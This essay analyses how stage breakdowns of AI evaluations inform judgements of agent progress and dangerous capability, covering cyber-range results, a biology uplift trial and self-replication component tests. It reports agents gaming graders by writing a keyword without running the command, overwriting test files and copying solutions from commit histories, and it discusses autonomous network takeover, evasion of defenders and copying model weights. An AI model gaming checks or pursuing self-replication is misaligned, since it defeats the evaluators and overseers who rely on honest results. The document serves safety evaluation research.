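Publishing the checkpoints lets other researchers examine them, but it also lets developers tune their agents to pass them. In the first example, Agent A fixed 40 of 100 bugs and failed to find the fault in 30 runs. If an agent passes the checkpoint for that stage by opening the right file, a developer can tell it to open every file, which lowers the stage's hazard from 30% to zero. If those 30 runs all then fail at the repair, the average share of checkpoints passed rises from 60% to 70%, but the agent still fixes 40 bugs.

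If the hazard at a stage falls but the success rate doesn't rise, that may therefore be a sign of gaming. A real improvement can have the same result, because the runs that it gets past that stage may fail later.

Existing benchmarks have had checkpoints like this. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack websites with known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause with a SLEEP command and learns from the delay. The grader checked only for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw overstated performance by 32.5%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any work.

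Agents can also find unintended shortcuts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A stage breakdown would count those runs as successes at every stage after the copying.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) guards against gaming by keeping the final test data away from the agent, having a separate agent compute the score, and using another to search each run for signs of gaming. Hiding the test data may not be enough, because *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that older benchmarks are less able to separate the best models, and that private test sets do not consistently prevent this after accounting for the benchmark's age. Developers can learn a benchmark's format from its scores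 even if they never see the tests. An evaluator can check for this by computing the same hazard profile on newly written tasks of similar difficulty. If a stage's hazard is low on the old tasks but high on the new ones, the improvement was probably specific to the benchmark.

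## What do breakdowns add to tests of dangerous capabilities?

Developers and governments also test AI systems for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. They need to judge whether a system can carry out a harmful process from start to finish. If it can't, they need to know what stopped it, because some obstacles offer much more protection than others.

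The threshold for a judgement about dangerous capabilities can be low. OpenAI describes its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A model's failure on a test helps to rule out this level only if there is good reason to think the model would also fail outside the test.

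### A 32-step network exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests agents on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a small company network and tries to take it over. Experts planted weaknesses in the network to create a planned route of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

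In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Claude Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed them all.

Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview because it leaves out its best runs, but it shows that most of the model's lead in the average comes from those three.

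In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Epoch AI explains that the April result for Mythos Preview came from an early internal version, while the organisations with access to the model received the stronger version tested in May. The April figure therefore probably understated the capability of the model those organisations had.

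With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could be due to chance. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the early version never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. The early version had got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the industrial part, so AISI noted at the time that its failure didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems.

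A breakdown by step shows where a run stalls, but not why. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not keep a long task going. Starting new runs at step 12, with the first 11 steps already done, would help distinguish between these explanations.

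### Why the average can rise while completions stay at zero

In this invented example, four models attempt a task with ten steps. Step 8 stops every run by the first three models, although each model does better than the last on the other steps. The fourth passes step 8 half the time.

| Model | Success at each other step | Success at step 8 | Mean steps completed | Runs that reach step 8 | Runs that finish |
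|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 0% | 2.1 | 8% | 0% |
| April | 90% | 0% | 4.7 | 48% | 0% |
| July | 99% | 0% | 6.7 | 93% | 0% |
| October | 99% | 50% | 8.1 | 93% | 46% |

The mean more than triples from January to July, but no run finishes the task. From July to October it rises by only 1.4 steps, the smallest increase in the table, but the completion rate jumps from zero to 46%. An evaluator who followed only completions would have no warning of the jump, and one who followed only the mean might miss how important the last increase was. The number of runs that fail at step 8 is a better warning, although in July nobody could have known whether steps 9 and 10 were easy.

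Opus 4.6 may have met an obstacle of this kind. If the risk of failure were the same at every step of The Last Ones, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts and would have only about a 9% chance of finishing none of ten. That is weak evidence, and AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run may also have contributed, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

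### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

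In these runs, the models completed the whole process, but it was missing some stages. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The range's computers had automated protection, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no person or AI system responded to the attacks. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

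The security firm Irregular did measure evasion in a separate evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September. It found a sharp increase in overall cyber capability, but its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the model 52% for evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion is the component that matters most against a network with active defenders, and an overall score would have hidden how little it changed.

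### Novices in a laboratory

People may also use AI as an assistant and do the work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used non-pathogenic materials. One group had language models and the internet, and the other had only the internet.

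The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded at all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table shows four of the five tasks separately. Each had a milestone, meant to capture partial progress, and a test of full success. The success rates for the last three tasks are derived from the published ratios and differences.

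| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, language models | Success, internet only | Success, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

The group with language models did better on the fifth task, pipetting, and on every task here except cloning. In cloning, more of them reached the milestone, but only 12 of those 22 people went on to succeed, compared with 14 of 18 in the other group. This may be a selection effect, if language models helped weaker participants reach the milestone, or the models may have been less useful at the end of the task, but the counts are too small to tell.

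In virus production, 14 people with language models succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone. The milestone was therefore not a required stage, and a hazard calculated from it would be meaningless.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with language models was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning. These 21 leads are not independent results, because anyone who completes the fourth step of a task also counts at the first three, so an early lead tends to carry forward. The researchers modeled this progress and estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

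Only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to tell from the 5.2% and 6.6% completion rates whether language models help. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the language models could have cut the chance of completion by about three quarters, or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

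They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This uses more of the data, but the researchers did the analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes both no effect and a lower success rate. The estimate of 1.42 is also for a single task. Cubing it would suggest almost three times as many completions of the three core tasks, but with the same model the researchers estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the whole sequence.

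The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one, and it covers only the models of mid-2025. Participants didn't have to obtain the materials or join the tasks into one continuous process, so even the nine who completed the core sequence did not show that they could do either.

### Components of self-replication

An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. AISI has tested this only in parts. Its *RepliBench* (2025) covers obtaining resources, obtaining the model's own weights, copying them to new computers and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested at the time, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, partly because they struggled with identity checks.

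A better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is a fairly low standard. If the tries are independent, a model meets it with a success rate of about 7% per try. The standard is relevant if the model can keep trying, but it is of little use for judging whether a model could complete a process that ends at the first failure.

More seriously, component rates don't determine how often a system would pass all the components together. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a process with five components and passes each component in six of them. If it passes all five in the same six attempts, it completes the process 60% of the time. But the 20 failures, four per component, are enough to put at least one in every attempt, in which case the completion rate is zero. If the components are independent, the expected rate is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

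For n components with pass rates p₁ to pₙ, the joint rate is at most the lowest pass rate and at least

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

or zero if that is negative. With five components, the range narrows only when the pass rates are high:

| Pass rate of each component | Lowest possible joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 8% | 60% |
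| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |

In the laboratory trial, treating the three core tasks as independent would underestimate how many participants completed all of them. Multiplying the separate success rates predicts 1.2% for the internet-only group and 2.0% for the language-model group, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. People who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

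Even these limits assume that each component is as hard within the full process as in a separate test. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular argues that testing tasks separately therefore underestimates risk, but if models fail because they can't combine their skills, separate tests would overestimate it.

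### Is one failing stage reassuring?

If a system always fails one stage of a process, it never completes the process, however well it handles the other stages. Safety judgements often rely on this kind of argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as TechInformed quotes it, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. It described agents that lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple errors.

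This applies only to systems working "without humans", which limits how reassuring it is. A person may be able to get the system past the one stage it can't manage, and another AI system might too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

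Retries weaken the argument when the system fails often but not always. If attempts are independent, a system that completes a process in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but someone who let it try 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Retries can also be cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its ranges cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model made less progress on The Last Ones than the other models in the comparison. But retries don't help with a stage the system can never pass, and in the real world a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

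The next model may also get past the obstacle, as happened on all three AISI ranges in 2026. On Cooling Tower, this took only a newer version of the same model. An obstacle can also block only the route that the test designer intended. Zero Energy had no planted route, and the models found their own.

Failure at one stage is therefore good evidence that a system working alone, within the limits of the test, is currently unlikely to complete the process, but weak evidence about what the same system could do with help or what its successor could do. The failure is more reassuring if every route to the harm passes through that stage, if people would struggle to supply the missing part, and if the system still fails after many attempts with generous limits.

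Evaluators can check some of this as they would test a repair, by completing the failing stage for the system. If the system then completes the remaining stages, the developer should plan for the possibility that someone will get past the failing one. The setup error in Zero Energy was in effect an accidental version of this test, because it let the models skip part of the break-in. AISI plans to start the next version from two positions, one outside the network and one inside, to measure separately how well a model gets in and what it can do once inside.
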